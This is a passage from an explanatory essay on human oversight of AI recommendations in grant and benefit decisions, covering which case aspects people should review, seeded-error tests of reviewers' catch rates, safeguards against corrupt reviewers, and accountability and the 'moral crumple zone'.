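Written reasons are weak evidence that a reviewer thought about a decision, now that software can produce them. Fox's spreadsheet had a separate rationale for each grant, copied from ChatGPT. Requiring reasons only for overrides also makes agreeing easier than overriding. If reading a file takes five minutes and explaining an override takes ten more, a reviewer can agree with 12 recommendations an hour but override only four. Asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements and overrides would remove this difference.

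People can review selected parts of a case as well as selected cases. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In*, divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. An AI scored all ten, and a rule chose which ones a person should judge. In its simplest form, the value of a human judgement on one aspect is

(its effect on the outcome)² × (the variation in people's scores that the AI's scores don't explain).

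Whether the AI's mistake is predictable matters more than its size. If the arts fund's software scores every applicant's accounts exactly one point too low, the fund can add the point back without reading anything. But if the software gives every choir a 7 for community benefit, while human reviewers' scores range from 2 to 9, the fund should ask a person, provided community benefit affects who gets the money.

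For 3,408 submissions to a machine learning conference, human judgements on three aspects predicted the average review score almost as well as judgements on all ten. The average errors differed by no more than 0.013 points. But a language model extracted these judgements from reviews people had already written, which Tan and colleagues say probably makes the errors look smaller. Nobody actually reviewed a paper on only three aspects. The judgements also predicted the reviewers' opinions, not the quality of the papers. An officer who judged only community benefit would never see the letter saying that the choir had disbanded.

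Protecting reviewers is relatively easy. Wagner points to EU aviation rules under which staff should not be punished for mistakes consistent with their training and experience, unless they were grossly negligent. A benefits office could treat overrides the same way. This protection might have helped the Polish clerks, but McDonald needed more power instead.

Appeals miss applicants who don't complain, but a fund can still help them by looking for patterns in the appeals it receives. If 30 groups complain that the software penalised them for short accounts, the fund can fix the scoring for everyone.

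### How to test a reviewer

Overrides alone don't show that reviewers are doing their job, though some organisations may cite them as proof. Suppose a reviewer changes ten of 1,000 recommendations, and all ten changes are right. She caught every error if the AI made ten, but only a tenth of them if it made 100. High agreement is just as ambiguous. The EDPS cites an audit in which Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases, which could reflect careless officers or a good tool.

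An organisation can tell the two reviewers apart by adding 20 fake applications with wrong recommendations (seeded errors). The perfect reviewer would catch all 20, and the other would catch about two. Suppose the reviewer being tested catches three. Her estimated catch rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%, which is imprecise but rules out a perfect reviewer. If she catches real errors at the same rate, there were about 67 in total, of which she corrected ten and missed about 57. The confidence interval puts that total anywhere from about 26 to 310. If she caught 15 of 100 seeded errors instead, the range would narrow to between 43 and 116.

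Airport security software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. Like an antagonistic AI, this gives her a reason to stay alert, but it doesn't require any bad recommendation to take effect.

The test can also change what it measures. Adding 20 errors to ten real ones triples the number she could find, and people catch common errors more easily than rare ones, so 15% may be too high. If she knows about the test, she may also become more suspicious. The planted errors should include wrongful refusals as well as wrongful awards, because the Greek teachers' results suggest that reviewers may treat the two differently. Someone also has to remove the fake applications before any money goes out.

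The organisation also needs to know how often she overturns correct recommendations. It can include applications with a known answer and a correct recommendation, then count how many she overturns. If the AI makes 67 errors in 1,000 recommendations and she catches 15% of them, her review adds more errors than it removes if she overturns more than about 1.1% of the correct recommendations.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers are making decisions by keeping the file the same and changing the AI's advice. It could take 100 old applications and show each to two reviewers, one with a recommendation to pay and the other with a recommendation to refuse. If both reviewers follow the advice nearly every time, the applications are making almost no difference. If they usually agree with each other despite the opposite advice, they are reading the files, although they may still be making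 the same mistakes.

### When the person judges worse than the AI

A reviewer could pass that test and still be unfair, because giving people more freedom to disagree with software also makes it easier for them to be prejudiced or corrupt. An officer with plenty of time and full authority could read the choir's whole application, then refuse it because she dislikes its religion or fund it because her brother sings in it. The car underwriters also had discretion, and they earned their lender less than an algorithm did.

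Organisations can partly guard against this by distrusting reviewers as well as software. TechDispatch describes a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux that includes rotating overseers, having several people decide together and letting those affected go to court. If one reviewer in ten would take a bribe, and two randomly chosen reviewers must approve each award, the chance that both are corrupt is about 1%. But requiring two approvals makes it easier for one prejudiced reviewer to block a deserving applicant. These measures also don't help much if the whole organisation shares the prejudice.

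If the AI makes fewer mistakes than a human, the case for a human judge has to rest on something other than accuracy. Suppose an AI makes 60 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and a conscientious caseworker deciding for herself makes 80. The people harmed by the extra 20 could reasonably ask what they get in return. One answer is accountability. The caseworker can explain her decision, and a court or an elected government can hold her responsible for it. Another is legitimacy, which means people accept her right to decide.

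Neither necessarily requires her to judge all 1,000 cases. An official could be accountable for the AI's rules and its published error rate, and someone with the power to reverse a result could hear every complaint. For decisions with a clear right answer, such as whether a household's income is below a limit, this arrangement seems better than accepting 20 more mistakes.

It works less well when people disagree about the goal, as Indonesian villagers and economists did about poverty. In such cases, letting people choose helps settle what the programme is for.

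Whether someone has the authority to make a decision can matter separately from whether the decision is accurate. Even if DOGE had cancelled only worthless NEH projects, the court would presumably still have ruled that it exceeded its powers.

Putting a person in charge can also make a system look accountable when it isn't. Kandikatla and Radeljić discuss the "moral crumple zone", in which a human takes the blame for a failure of opaque software, much as part of a car absorbs a crash. If a caseworker has four seconds per file, disciplining her for a wrongful refusal protects whoever set her caseload. Wagner argues that liability should match control, and that companies should not escape liability by adding a human who has almost no control.

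An agency should therefore say which benefit it expects from human review. If it expects accuracy, it should publish how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they introduce. If it expects accountability, it should say who is responsible, which results that person can reverse and how many extra mistakes the review causes.
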